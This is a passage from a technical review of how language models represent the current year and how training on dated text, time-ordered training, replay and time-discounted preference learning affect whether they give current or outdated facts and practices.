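Fine-tuning raised the score on 2022 answers by 62%. The score in the last column, which is based on whichever year each answer matches best, barely changed. Fine-tuning therefore mostly changed which year's answer the model gave and added little knowledge. Fine-tuning on answers from random years did not shift the model's answers towards the present, so practice with the question format cannot explain the gain.

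The same method can also make a model treat an earlier year as the present. Fine-tuning on 2010 answers raised the score for that year to as much as 2.8 times the original. The researchers got the best results when they tuned the model to 2019, and they suggest this is because text about the latest years was still scarce when training ended.

Part of the problem is therefore the third failure from the first section, in which a model has learned something but doesn't use it. The size of that part is unclear. The gap between 17.2 and 55.9 exaggerates it, because a test question had about 17 different answers over the years and any of them counts as correct in the last column.

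On short factual questions, prompting worked almost as well as fine-tuning. The researchers added "as of year 2022, the answer is" to each question and showed the model five examples with 2022 answers.

### The stated year and the implied year

*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the year a model states when asked from the year its grammar implies. A prompt is much less effective at changing the implied year.

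To find the stated year, they use ten prompts such as "As of today, what is the year?" and average the answers. To find the implied year, they give the model the start of a sentence, such as "In 1960 there", and look at the next verb. A model will probably continue with "was" for 1960 and "will" for 2040. The implied year is the first one for which

p(was) + p(were) < p(is) + p(are) + p(will)

The researchers measured the implied year in 13 base models, which haven't yet been trained to act as chatbots. It differed from the real training cutoff by 0.85 years on average. An older method, based on which month's version of Wikipedia a model predicts best, was off by 2.71 years. The verb test is therefore an easy way to estimate a cutoff that a developer hasn't published. Its estimates tend to be slightly early, with eight of the 13 falling before the cutoff year and only one after it.

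The implied year poorly predicts which facts a model will give. The same researchers asked OLMo 2 models about 18 things that change regularly, using prompts such as "The most recent Summer Olympics was held in the city of". The base models' verb tenses implied 2023 or 2024, close to their cutoff of December 2023, but they named the latest correct answer only 4% of the time and an older one 81% of the time.

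The mixture formula may explain this. People wrote about "the most recent Olympics" in many different years, so the phrase gives a base model little basis for naming the latest host. The verb test puts the year in the sentence, which removes most of that ambiguity.

### How training sets each year

OLMo 2's developers published its training data, so van Adrichem and colleagues could trace where each model's implied year came from. The models train first on a large collection of web text, then on a smaller, more carefully selected one. Between these stages, the implied year moved from 2021 to 2023 in the one-billion-parameter model and from 2022 to 2024 in the seven-billion-parameter model. The researchers also counted the verbs that followed "In [year] there" in samples of the two collections. The counts alone implied 2020 for the first collection and 2024 for the second, so the implied year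 seems to follow the text closely. Later chatbot training left the models' implied years almost unchanged.

The stated year develops later in training. Before chatbot training, the smaller model's stated year averaged 2011 across the ten prompts, with a standard deviation of 15 years. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example conversations, its stated year was 2023 for every prompt.

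The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning with altered conversations. When they removed every example that contained a number of 1000 or more, the model consistently answered 2021. When they shifted all the years in the conversations by a fixed amount, the model's answer moved by almost exactly that amount. Learning to answer questions seems to make the answer consistent, and the dates in the conversations largely determine which year the model gives.

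A model fine-tuned on recent conversations can therefore give a recent date while most of its other habits still come from older text.

### Three ways to move the year

The simplest way to update a model is to state the date in its system prompt, the instructions that come before a conversation. Van Adrichem and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller OLMo 2 with the system prompt "The current year is 2023", then replaced 2023 with every year from 1900 to 2250. The stated year matched the prompt in 94.6% of the 351 cases. The implied year matched in only 1.7% and was always between 2019 and 2030.

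They also tried both the fine-tuning with shifted years and a weight edit, which directly changes some of the numbers a model has learned. The edit targeted the links between years and verb tenses. The table gives the implied year after each method.

| Target year | Date in the prompt | Fine-tuning with shifted years | Weight edit for tenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 2022 | 2020 | 1988 |
| 2005 | 2020 | 2020 | 1999 |
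| 2008 | 2020 | 2020 | 2005 |
| 2017 | 2020 | 2020 | 2017 |
| 2029 | 2029 | 2029 | 2029 |
| 2041 | 2024 | 2040 | 2041 |
| 2058 | 2030 | 2050 | 2060 |
| 2223 | 2023 | 2022 | 2223 |

Only the weight edit moved the implied year close to every target, but it left the stated year at 2022 or 2023. A different edit, aimed at the stated year, moved that year exactly to the target but left the implied year between 2020 and 2023. No single method moved both reliably. Combining the tense edit with a date in the prompt might move both, but the researchers don't report trying it.

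The 1.7% figure comes from one small model, and others varied widely. With only a system prompt, Qwen3.5 27B and Qwen3.5 9B both stated the right year every time, but the 27B model implied it 53.3% of the time and the 9B model only 1.1%. Larger models weren't consistently better.

The test is also harder than normal use. A company that tells a chatbot today's date usually needs to move the model's assumed present forward by a year or two, not to 1900 or 2250. A model told that it is 2223 should write "In 2150 there was", a phrase that almost never appears in its training text. In the table, the prompt did move the model's present to 2029, but one success doesn't show that small moves work reliably.

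### Recalling the past and ignoring the future

A date in the prompt changes factual answers more, but its effect depends on the question. In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) told three models to answer as if their training had ended in an earlier year. The models switched answers about 82.5% of the time when a question asked directly about something that had since changed, but only about 19.2% of the time when later events affected the answer indirectly. On one such indirect question, a model given a cutoff of 2018 should predict that the Tokyo Olympics will take place in 2020, because its answer shouldn't reflect the pandemic that delayed them until 2021.

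Two models trained to reason before answering did much better on the indirect questions, at 48–72%. But in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that asking GPT-4o, which lacks this training, to think step by step halved its success on a stricter version of the test, from 50.5% to 25.1%. They suspect that the extra reasoning brought up later events. GPT-4o's success rose to 66.4% with a prompt that had it first restate its cutoff and then recall a relevant fact with its date.

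Later knowledge can influence an answer even when the model doesn't mention it. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), nine models were told to estimate the chances of events using only what they could have known before 2023. Their forecasts were much better for events covered by their training text than for later ones. The instruction closed only 48% of that gap, although about 98% of the written reasoning didn't mention later events.

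Difficulty alone does not explain the higher error on later questions. On questions about the end of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, trained on text up to January 2025, had an average squared error of 0.136, while GPT-5.1, trained on text up to September 2024, had 0.204. The two models did about equally well on events that neither one's training text covered.

The same difficulty would probably affect requests about old practice. A model can answer "What did the 2008 guideline say about blood glucose?" by recalling a dated fact. But to "treat this patient as a good doctor would have in 2008", it has to set aside the NICE-SUGAR trial, which found in 2009 that tight glucose control increased deaths. The model could avoid mentioning the trial and still choose the looser target because of it.

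Moving a model's assumed present forward may be easier, because the model only has to use what it has learned. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives an example in which telling a model that its cutoff was November 2023 led it to describe a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that month. A single example can't show how often this works, and no prompt can bring out a practice that the model never saw.

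### How a year selects a fact

Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, studied what happens inside a model when the correct answer depends on a date in the prompt. Given "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", a model should answer Real Madrid, and with 2020 it should answer Juventus. The researchers worked with activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text, in four models with seven or eight billion parameters.

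The researchers blocked information about the year from reaching different parts of the sentence and found that the year affects the answer by two main routes. In the first, the year changes how the model represents the name. When the researchers copied the representation of "Ronaldo" from a 2010 sentence into a 2020 sentence, Real Madrid became more likely and Juventus less likely, while the probabilities of his other teams barely changed. In the second, the model uses the year directly when it is about to produce the answer. The combined effect of the two routes is roughly the sum of their separate effects. The first route mattered more for political offices and the second for sports teams.

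Much of the link between year and answer seems to be specific to each subject. The researchers tested whether the year changes every name in the same way by estimating the change for a given year from other names. The estimated change produced at most about a quarter of the effect of the name's own change. If the change were the same for every name, a developer could apply it everywhere to bring all the model's facts up to date.

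Van Adrichem and colleagues found that a single direction in OLMo 2's activations carried the information about a year that determines verb tense. Copying the value along that direction from one sentence to another could switch the verb from past to future. They found no comparably consistent mechanism for the stated year.

Together, these results make it unlikely that a model has one internal setting for the present that developers could adjust. Niwa and colleagues studied only questions that the models already answered correctly for at least two different years, so their results explain how a date leads a model to the right answer for that year but not why it often fails to.

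### Traces of training order

A model's activations also contain a trace of how recently it trained on something. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (*Fresh in Memory*, 2025) fine-tuned a small Llama model in six stages, each with facts about a different set of people. They replaced the people's names with invented ones, such as "prickly cyan mouse", so that the model couldn't rely on anything it had learned before.

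A simple classifier that used only the activations could distinguish names from the first and last stages with over 90% accuracy, even for names it had not trained on. In a two-stage version, the researchers fine-tuned the model itself to report a name's stage, and it was right about 80% of the time.

If a developer trained a model on text in the order people wrote it, the model might carry a rough record of which era each piece of knowledge came from, even for undated text. This could help with era detection. But the record follows the order of training, not the date of writing. When the researchers trained again on an early set, that set moved to the most recent position. An old textbook that appeared late in training would therefore look new.

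The trace also forms only when the model is trained on the eras separately. When the researchers mixed all six sets from the start, the classifier did no better than chance. When they mixed the sets only after the six stages, accuracy fell to about 63% but remained above chance. A developer who shuffles decades of text before training is therefore unlikely to recover its order this way.

Superseded practices are a particularly hard case because the same subject appears in both eras. For example, insulin appears in a hospital's records both before and after the hospital changes its glucose target. In the closest experiment, Krasheninnikov and colleagues included the same people in two training stages but asked different questions about them in each. The classifier could tell which stage a question came from only about 60% of the time, and further training on mixed data removed the trace completely.

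### From facts to treatments and code

These experiments tested facts, forecasts, word meanings and verb tenses, but not whether a model prescribes an old treatment or writes code in an old style. The best reason to expect the findings to apply at least partly to such practices is that fine-tuning Llama 2 also affected its answers to unrelated questions. If fine-tuning affects practices in the same way, a developer could fine-tune a model on current examples from a few well-documented fields and get more current answers in others.

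The main reason for doubt is that examples of a practice often don't include dates. A model can learn when Ronaldo played for Real Madrid from sentences that contain both the team and the year. A line of Go code or an order for a blood test rarely contains the year it was written, so the model may learn few direct links between the year and the practice. A date in the prompt would then have little effect on which practice the model follows.

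Earlier results fit this explanation but don't prove it. Adding a library version to the prompt did not consistently make generated code more accurate. Medical guidelines usually do have a year attached, and in the test by Guan and colleagues, naming the earlier guideline's year made GPT-5 choose the old recommendation more often, though still in a minority of cases.

The practices a model follows depend strongly on other clues, such as the style of the surrounding code. Models seem to learn which functions and variable names belong together, even if they don't learn which year they come from. Including a few lines of code in the current style might therefore work better than stating today's date. The best prompt for Llama 2 included five examples with current answers as well as the year, so the year alone may not explain its success.

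Examples also have limits, at least for prose. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, found that prompting models to write as people from an earlier period did not produce convincing text. Fine-tuning on period writing helped, but readers could still tell the results from authentic period writing. Replacing an outdated loop, though, requires only one choice to be right for the period, rather than the hundreds of small choices needed to imitate a whole style.

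Researchers could test this directly with fairly few resources. They could take the version of Llama 2 tuned to 2022 facts and count how often it uses functions that libraries had deprecated by then, compared with the original model. They could also vary the year in a chatbot's system prompt and record the year it states, the year its verb tenses imply, and the treatments or functions it chooses. If the stated year changed but the choices didn't, the model would need training that links practices to dates, for example by attaching a date to each document.

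## Training language models on dated text

To label a document with its date, a developer has to know when it was written. Web text collections usually record only when a program downloaded, or crawled, each page. As Yan, Tang and colleagues point out in *DATEDGPT* (2026), a page crawled in 2015 may date from the 1990s.

A web page's crawl date is the latest date the page could have been written, so the crawl date is good enough for keeping later knowledge out of a model. It is much less useful for finding superseded practice, since a treatment guide from 2009 that is still online in 2024 can enter the collection as a 2024 document.

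Repeated copies make the problem worse. For *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) built a training set from 114 monthly snapshots of the web, taken between May 2013 and July 2024. They removed near-identical pages within each snapshot but not between snapshots, so a page that stayed online could appear many times, each time with a later date. Li and colleagues warn that removing those repeats may also delete updated pages on which a few key facts have changed but most of the text has not. For example, it might delete a revised guideline in which only one dose is new.

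### Dating books and official documents

In *Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery*, Fittschen, Li and colleagues (2025) needed dates for the books in Project Gutenberg, a free online library. They matched authors' names and birth dates from Wikidata, a public database, to the library's catalogue, allowing for small differences in spelling. They then gave a language model each book's title and author and asked for the year it was written. To check this step, they dated 1,054 works by hand.

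| Model | Within 1 year | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63% | 81% |
| GPT-4 | 74% | 89% |
| GPT-4o | 82% | 84% |

GPT-4o's scores may be slightly too high because the researchers rechecked the works it had dated wrongly and, where they found a second plausible date, accepted either one.

They chose Llama for the full collection, which they divided into periods of 30 to 70 years. An error of a few years seldom puts a book in the wrong period. The same error would matter far more for PyTorch's least-squares function, whose recommended name changed twice in under two years. The method also relies on what the model already knows about a book, so it wouldn't work for an anonymous web page or a hospital note.

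Professional guidance is harder to date. Krishnan, Chang and Nagaraj (2026), in *ORQA*, wrote 480 questions about 116 occupations from the websites of regulators, licensing boards and professional societies. To identify which source documents were newer than each model's training cutoff, they used a year in the web address for 86 questions and assumed a date for the whole website for another 133. They could not date the sources for the other 261 questions (54%).

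Krishnan and colleagues used a simple automated method that checked only web addresses and websites, and it found a specific year for just 18% of the questions. Searching the documents themselves, which often state a date, would probably have dated many more. The result is still discouraging, because these are the kinds of documents that announce new rules.

### A date before each document

The simplest form of date conditioning puts the date in front of each document. Dhingra and colleagues introduced this for language models in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (2022). According to *TiMoE* (Faro, Fan and colleagues, 2025), Dhingra's team trained T5 with a timestamp before every passage, which also let developers update the model quickly with newer dated text.

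People seldom put a date in front of their questions, but a model that always had a prefix during training does worse without one. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, using web addresses instead of dates. They put a line such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org" before each document and trained the model to predict only the document. They removed the prefixes for the last 10% of training so that the model would learn to work without them.

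The table gives average scores on ten tests of knowledge and reasoning, with no prefix in the test questions. Each model had 1.6 billion parameters and trained on 160 billion tokens.

| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| No prefixes | 55.7 |
| Prefixes throughout | 50.3 |
| Prefixes on 90% of text, mixed throughout | 56.4 |
| Prefixes for the first 90% of training, then none | 56.7 |

The weaned model made up the loss and did as well as an ordinary model trained on 50% more text. Each result comes from a single run, so the difference between the last two rows may be noise, but the drop with prefixes throughout is too large to dismiss.

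The weaned model still responded to prefixes. On a test of common-sense questions, it scored 54.7% with no prefix, 60.9% with the address of a trivia site, and 53.6% with the address of a forum known for offensive posts. A model weaned off dates might likewise respond to a date that a user supplies.

A year may do less for a model's general ability than a web address does, because it is a much coarser label that groups together a huge number of unrelated documents. When Gao and colleagues replaced each address with a random string, the average score stayed at 56.7, so the benefit seems to come from grouping related documents. The score fell to 56.2 when they kept only the ending of each address, such as "org".

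For choosing between eras, what matters is how much the date helps the model predict what people did. Zhao and Zhu (2026), in *Specialists Learn Faster*, express this as the difference between the lowest loss a model can reach without the year and the lowest it can reach with it:

L(without year) − L(with year) = I(V; Y | F)

F is the item being predicted, such as a person's employer, V is its value and Y is the year. The right-hand side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the year reduces uncertainty about the value, given F. In the ten-year hospital example, F is the patient's condition and V is the treatment. Without the year, the best possible prediction is the 70/30 split, which has an average loss of 0.61. Including the year can reduce that loss to zero. For a treatment that never changed, including the year doesn't reduce the loss.

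Training therefore rewards a model for using the date in exactly those cases where practice has changed. The reward is smaller when other clues already reveal the era, as the surrounding names often do in old code.

Weaning could also bring back the original problem if the undated text in the final stage comes from every year, because the model would learn to answer undated questions with a mixture of eras. Using only recent text in that stage should make current practice the default, while the dated text from earlier in training would let users ask about the past. Gao and colleagues measured general ability and didn't test dates, so it is unknown whether a date prefix would make a model recommend outdated practices less often.

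### Separate models for separate periods

Faro and colleagues kept the eras apart by training a separate model on each. They divided 100 billion tokens of web text, crawled from 2013 to 2024, into six two-year periods and trained a model of 480 million parameters on each. When someone asks a question with a date t, their system, TiMoE, ignores every model whose period ends after t. It averages the predictions of the rest:

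P(next word) = Σ_{k ≤ t} w_k · P_k(next word)

Here P_k is the prediction of the model for period k, and the weights w_k add up to one. The weights can be equal, or a small network can learn to set them from the question's text. In the most elaborate version, the researchers also trained each model further on text from its own period while combining its predictions with those of the others.

This has the same form as the mixture formula in the first section, but the developer can now control the weights. Adding a new period requires only one new model, and the older models keep everything they learned.

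To test TiMoE, Faro and colleagues wrote 10,063 multiple-choice questions about facts that changed between 2013 and 2024. The wrong options were mostly answers from earlier or later years. TiMoE's two trained versions scored about three percentage points higher than ordinary models with around three billion parameters. A question about 2024 uses all six of TiMoE's models, which total 2.9 billion parameters, although Faro and colleagues emphasise how small the models are.

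TiMoE did worse on general ability, averaging 49.6% on eight standard tests, compared with 52.5% for a single model trained on all the text. The most likely reason is that none of TiMoE's six models was trained on more than a quarter of the text during the main stage.

TiMoE also gives less protection against superseded practice than its design might suggest. It excludes models from after the requested year but keeps all the earlier ones, so the 2013–2014 model still contributes to answers about today. The researchers tried using only the model for the requested period, but such a model has learned from far less text. Their dates are also crawl dates, and they acknowledge that each period may contain much older material. They tested how well the system handles time only with questions about facts, such as who held an office, and not with questions about how to do something.

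Yan and colleagues trained twelve separate models, one for each yearly cutoff from 2013 to 2024, and did not combine them. They trained each 1.3-billion-parameter model from scratch on about 100 billion tokens, which took around 2,000 hours of A100 computing time.

They also had to keep later knowledge out of the example conversations that turn a base model into a chatbot, since present-day people or models write most of these examples. For each year, they had a language model turn documents into about 60,000 question-and-answer pairs. The model could use only words from the source document and a fixed list of connecting words, such as pronouns and conjunctions, and a program discarded any pair that broke this rule.

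The twelve chatbots had similar general ability, with average scores from 39.4 for the 2013 model to 41.8 for the 2024 model. The base models became steadily worse at predicting company news headlines from after their cutoffs, which is good evidence that later text had been kept out of their training data. The chatbots also rated headlines as good or bad news for a company's shares. When a model's cutoff came before the headline, a typical increase in its rating went with a next-day return 0.28 percentage points higher. When the 2024 model rated all the headlines, the figure was 0.33, which suggests that training on text from after the headlines had helped it.

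Training a separate model from scratch on old text excludes later knowledge more reliably than asking a finished model to ignore it. Fine-tuning a finished model on old text doesn't remove that knowledge. Fittschen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on books from 1750–1820 and asked it to complete a sentence about police towing cars. Its first choice was "pound", in a sense first recorded in 1970. Models trained from scratch on the same books didn't have the word among their top 100 guesses. However, they were less fluent, scoring 70–74% on a grammar test across the five periods, compared with 82% for the original Llama.

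A cutoff removes later text but keeps all earlier text, so the 2024 model has still learned from text about practices that people had already abandoned. A model with an early cutoff is better suited to questions about past practice. Yan and colleagues tested their models on general ability, headlines and share prices, but not on professional practice.

### Training in time order

Another approach is to train one model on text in the order it appeared, so that the newest text influences the model last. Each round of training can make the model forget what it learned before. Developers limit this with replay, which mixes some older text into each new round.

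Li and colleagues tested this on models with three billion parameters. They trained each model on the snapshot from May 2013, then updated it with each of the next 113. In month t, a fraction α of the training text was new, and every earlier month supplied an equal part of the rest:

share of each earlier month = (1 − α) / (t − 1)

Researchers compared three values of α, the share of training text that was new. With α = 1, the model saw only new text. With α = 1/2, half the text was replayed from earlier months. With α = 1/t, where t is the number of months so far, each month had an equal share. They also trained a new model from scratch about every two years, which used 2.6 times as much computing in total.

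The choice of α affects how quickly a new practice displaces the one it supersedes in the training data. Suppose the ten-year hospital updates its model monthly, and its doctors switch treatments after 84 months. With α = 1/2, the new treatment makes up half of the relevant training examples in the first month after the switch and a small majority from the second month on. With α = 1/t, it remains a minority for seven years, as it would if the hospital had pooled the records.

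The table gives each method's prediction loss relative to that of a model trained on all the months at once. Lower is better, and a difference of 0.08 means about 8% higher perplexity, a measure of how uncertain the predictions are. The last three columns use answers or documentation from around the time of each update. For Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, the test used answers that the asker had accepted.

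| Training | Web, earlier months | Web, current month | Stack Overflow | PyTorch documentation | NumPy documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New text only | 0.082 | −0.011 | 0.045 | −0.002 | 0.070 |
| Half replayed | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.065 | 0.032 | 0.038 |
| Equal share for every month | 0.001 | 0.044 | 0.087 | 0.119 | 0.038 |
| New model every two years | −0.003 | 0.037 | 0.056 | 0.057 | 0.008 |

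On general web text, using replayed text for half of the training data was a good compromise because it prevented most of the forgetting while only modestly reducing performance on current text. When Li and colleagues also lowered the learning rate from month to month, the updated model nearly matched the retrained models on earlier months and outperformed them on the current month.

The best amount of replay depended on the subject. Replay helped with mathematics questions, where the early snapshots were the most useful, and with NumPy, an old library that features most in the early snapshots. It hurt with PyTorch, which first appeared in 2016. Li and colleagues explain that replay gives too much weight to pages from before PyTorch existed. As with the Stanford hospital's diagnoses, no single rate of discounting old data suits every subject.

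Discounting older text more gradually didn't clearly help. One method, tried in shorter runs, replayed recent months more heavily, giving each group of ten months half as much text as the next newer group. This reduced the loss on PyTorch documentation from 0.110 with evenly spread replay to 0.087, but across all the tests it usually did worse than raising the share of new text to 70%.

These scores don't measure whether a model would write a deprecated function. Most of a library's documentation stays the same from one version to the next, so a model can predict it well and still tend to write an old function. The model given only new text also had the lowest loss of the four on older versions of the PyTorch documentation. It would probably have done worse on those versions if its good scores had come from replacing old PyTorch knowledge with new. Li and colleagues used prediction loss because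 right-or-wrong tests gave results too noisy to compare.

### The order of changing facts

Training order also affects how much work it takes to correct a fact later. Zhao and Zhu invented 25,000 people, each with a birthday, birth city, university, field of study, employer and employer's city. Some of these details changed between 2000 and 2024. They trained small models on the same records in two orders, one with each person's records in time order and the other with the records shuffled.

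The models trained in time order answered correctly about the latest facts but quickly lost accuracy on earlier ones, while those trained on shuffled, dated records could answer for any year. The formula for the value of a date helps explain the difference. A person's employer rarely changes over a short period, so a model trained on the records in order gains almost nothing from the date and doesn't learn to use it. Shuffling puts the same person's different employers close together in training, and the model can only pick the right one by using the date.

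Zhao and Zhu then changed one fact at a time, for example switching a person's employer from Google to PepsiCo. They counted the training steps until the new answer became more probable than the old one.

| Model size | Dates in training text | Steps after time-ordered training | Steps after shuffled training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 million | No | 51 | 88 |
| 110 million | Yes | 53 | 73 |
| 682 million | No | 49 | 118 |
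| 682 million | Yes | 54 | 87.5 |

Across all their comparisons, time order saved between 27% and 58% of the steps. The researchers derived an approximate formula for the number of steps N:

N ≈ D / (η · A · ‖g‖)

D is the initial gap between the log-probabilities of the old and new answers, and η is the learning rate. The size of the gradient, ‖g‖, measures how strongly the first training step pushes the model towards the new answer. A is a constant fitted once for all the models. Predicted and actual steps had a correlation of 0.91.

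The reduction in steps came mostly from the larger gradient. In the larger undated pair, the time-ordered model's gap was 1.10 times the other model's, but its gradient was 2.40 times as large. The formula predicts that it needs 46% as many steps, and it needed 42%. The formula is less accurate for the smaller dated pair, where it predicts 51% and the result was 73%.

Fast updating is of limited use if the model has forgotten the past, so Zhao and Zhu combined the two orders by shuffling the records from earlier years and putting the most recent ones in time order. Of the arrangements they tried, only this one produced a model that did well on both dated questions about the past and undated questions about the present. The model also needed 16–44% fewer steps to update than one trained on the same records in fully shuffled order, and each update damaged fewer other facts.

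The same arrangement worked when an existing model, Gemma 2 9B, was trained a little further. Its accuracy on undated questions about current facts rose from 42% to 98%. Much of that gain may come from training on the records at all, but their order also mattered, since a version trained on the same records in shuffled order needed 1.8 times as many steps for later updates.

Among these studies, Zhao and Zhu's experiment comes closest to superseded practice. They invented software tools whose details, such as the web address a program should contact, changed from version to version. Models trained with older versions shuffled and recent ones in order answered 98–99% of questions about the latest version correctly and kept their knowledge of older ones. But each question tested only one detail of a tool. Writing a program or treating a patient requires many choices that depend on the situation,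 and Zhao and Zhu didn't test whether models would update those as easily.

### What each design keeps

The table compares the designs using the ten-year hospital. It gives the share of cases in which a model would choose the old treatment, first when asked about today and then when asked about year five. The correct shares are 0% and 100%. The calculation assumes that every model matches its training data perfectly and completely forgets anything missing from its latest round of training, so real differences would be smaller.

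| Design | Today | Year five |
|---|---|---|
| One model, no dates | 70% | 70% |
| Dated documents, then undated text from all years | 70% | 100% |
| Dated documents, then undated text from the last three years | 0% | 100% |
| A model for each cutoff year | 70% | 100% |
| Two-year models, equal weights | 70% | 100% |
| Two-year models, requested period only | 0% | 100% |
| Monthly training in time order, no replay | 0% | 0% |
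| Monthly training in time order, half replayed | 35% | 35% |

Two designs answer both questions correctly. The first uses only the model for the requested period, which has learned from two years of records instead of ten, and this would be a serious problem for rare diseases. The second trains one model on all the records, with dated documents first and recent undated text afterward, and it looks like the best choice where reliable dates exist. Hospitals have reliable dates because their computers record when doctors place orders. Developers using text from the open web would first have to find a way to date it reliably.

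A model trained in time order without replay also gives the right answer for today, but it loses older knowledge. Some of that knowledge was never out of date, as the results for mathematics and NumPy show. The model also loses the ability to interpret old records, which doctors and lawyers still have to read.

Fittschen and colleagues give a small example of a model failing to interpret old text. They had their models complete a sentence about a pig disease called "cholera", a use first recorded in 1837. The word ranked about twelfth among the predictions of the model trained on books from 1750–1820, but it wasn't in the top 100 for the model trained on books from 1910–1940, when "cholera" mainly meant a particular human disease. The rankings for the periods in between moved up and down, and this is only one word, but a model trained only on recent medical records could misinterpret an old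 chart in the same way. A hospital therefore has good reason to keep old records, with their dates, in the training data, even if it never wants the model to copy the treatments in them.

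## Preferences and moral views that change over time

Developers train chatbots on people's judgments as well as on text, and those judgments can go out of date too. Raters who once preferred long, formal answers may come to prefer short ones, and views about punishment or the treatment of animals change over generations. A hospital trial can show whether a new treatment works better than the old one, but no similar test exists for tastes or moral views, so it is harder to say which judgments a model should stop copying.

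### One reward for two eras

Most preference learning uses the formula from the first section, which is called the Bradley-Terry model. An equivalent form shows that only the difference between the two answers' scores, or rewards, matters:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

When two answers have equal rewards, each has an even chance of being preferred. The answer with the higher reward has a 73% chance if the difference is 1 and an 88% chance if it is 2. Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded judgments as likely as possible. With only two answers to compare, the best-fitting difference is the natural logarithm of the ratio of one answer's wins to the other's.

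Suppose a company has ten years of comparisons, and every rater preferred the old style of answer for the first seven years and the new one for the last three. With equal weights, the old style's reward is higher by ln(7/3), or about 0.85. With a two-year half-life, the last three years have a total weight of 2.21 and the first seven have 1.10, as in the hospital example, so the new style's reward is higher by ln(2.21/1.10), or about 0.70.

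Both numbers are wrong about the raters. A difference of 0.70 implies that a third of people still prefer the old style, but nobody does. The model can't distinguish a divided population from one that changed its mind.

The size of the difference matters because developers rarely train a chatbot on reward alone. They also penalise it for moving too far from a reference model, usually the version that existed before this stage of training. The best policy under both pressures is

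π(a|x) ∝ π_ref(a|x) · exp(r(x,a) / τ)

Here x is the user's prompt, π_ref is the reference model and τ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the reference model learned from the same ten years of data and uses the old style 70% of the time. With the time-weighted rewards, the trained chatbot still uses the old style 54% of the time when τ is 1, and about 0.2% of the time when τ is 0.1. *Controllable AI* (2026) notes that such a penalty limits how far a model can drift but doesn't repair an outdated reward. In this example the penalty also does some harm by keeping the chatbot close to habits the reference model learned from old text.

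### A loss that discounts old comparisons

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, let the reward vary with time, so that r(x,a,t) is the reward of answer a at time t. They want the reward at the present time T, but few comparisons are that recent. They therefore treat every older comparison as evidence about the present reward and give it less weight the older it is. The rewards they look for minimise

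−Σ_i γ^(T − t_i − 1) · log σ(r(x_i, a_i, T) − r(x_i, a_i′, T))

In comparison i, a rater at time t_i preferred answer a_i to answer a_i′. A comparison from the latest time step has a weight of 1, and older ones have less because the discount γ is between 0 and 1. As γ approaches 1, the formula approaches the ordinary Bradley-Terry likelihood. Discounting by γ is equivalent to half-life weighting, and a γ of 0.95 gives a half-life of about 13.5 time steps.

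The next step removes the need for a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, is a widely used method that rearranges the formula for the best policy to express the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x,a,T) = τ log(π(a|x) / π_ref(a|x)) + τ log Z(x)

Z(x) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. It is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Son and colleagues substitute this expression into the weighted likelihood to get the loss for their method, non-stationary DPO:

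L(π) = −Σ_i γ^(T − t_i − 1) · log σ(τ log(π(a_i|x_i) / π_ref(a_i|x_i)) − τ log(π(a_i′|x_i) / π_ref(a_i′|x_i)))

A developer can train the chatbot directly on this loss. Each comparison pushes the chatbot towards the preferred answer, and pushes harder if the chatbot currently ranks the two answers the wrong way round. The discount weakens this push more for older comparisons.

Son and colleagues assume nothing about how preferences change except that the total change is limited. If θ_t stands for the parameters of the best policy at time t, they require

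Σ_t ‖θ_{t+1} − θ_t‖ ≤ B

One sudden reversal can use up the budget B, and so can a long series of small changes. In their proof, they set the discount to γ = 1 − √(B / (dT)), where d is the number of parameters, so more drift means faster discounting. For a simple class of policies, they show that the expected shortfall from the best policy shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/4), where n is the number of comparisons. Halving the guaranteed shortfall therefore takes 16 times as much data, compared with four times as much under standard guarantees for preferences that never change.

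A developer would have trouble using this result to choose a discount, because the choice requires knowing B in advance. The guarantee also works only if preferences eventually settle. If they keep drifting at a steady rate, B grows with the data and the bound stops shrinking.

### Simulated changes of preference

Son and colleagues simulated every change of preference in their experiments. They took existing prompts and answers, assigned each comparison to one of 100 time steps, and used a rule to decide which answer the imaginary raters preferred at that step. They then trained Llama 2 7B and tested whether it ranked new pairs of answers as the raters would at step 101.

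In one dataset, built from international opinion surveys, the preferences gradually shifted from those of respondents in the United States to those of respondents in Germany, Japan or Brazil. Non-stationary DPO ranked more than 60% of pairs correctly, compared with about 55% for ordinary DPO. In another dataset, the labels switched abruptly from one automated scoring model to another. In the third, they changed from a helpfulness score to a safety score, either abruptly or gradually.

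The advantage of discounting reached about 20 percentage points when most preferences reversed and the change came late. This is roughly what one would expect from the weights. If the labels switch at step 81, the new ones make up 20% of the comparisons, but with a γ of 0.95 they get about 65% of the weight. When no preferences changed, the two methods did equally well.

For the helpfulness and safety data, Son and colleagues calculated γ from the date of the change, which they had chosen themselves. A company with real ratings would have to guess γ, but a rough guess may be enough, since any γ from 0.5 to 0.9 led to similar final accuracy in a smaller synthetic test.

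They also tried a form of date conditioning, adding the time step to each prompt and using ordinary DPO, but it made no meaningful difference. The test used a time step that the model had never seen in training, so this is weak evidence against attaching dates to preference data. It does suggest that a model given only a number for the date won't necessarily learn that tastes have changed.

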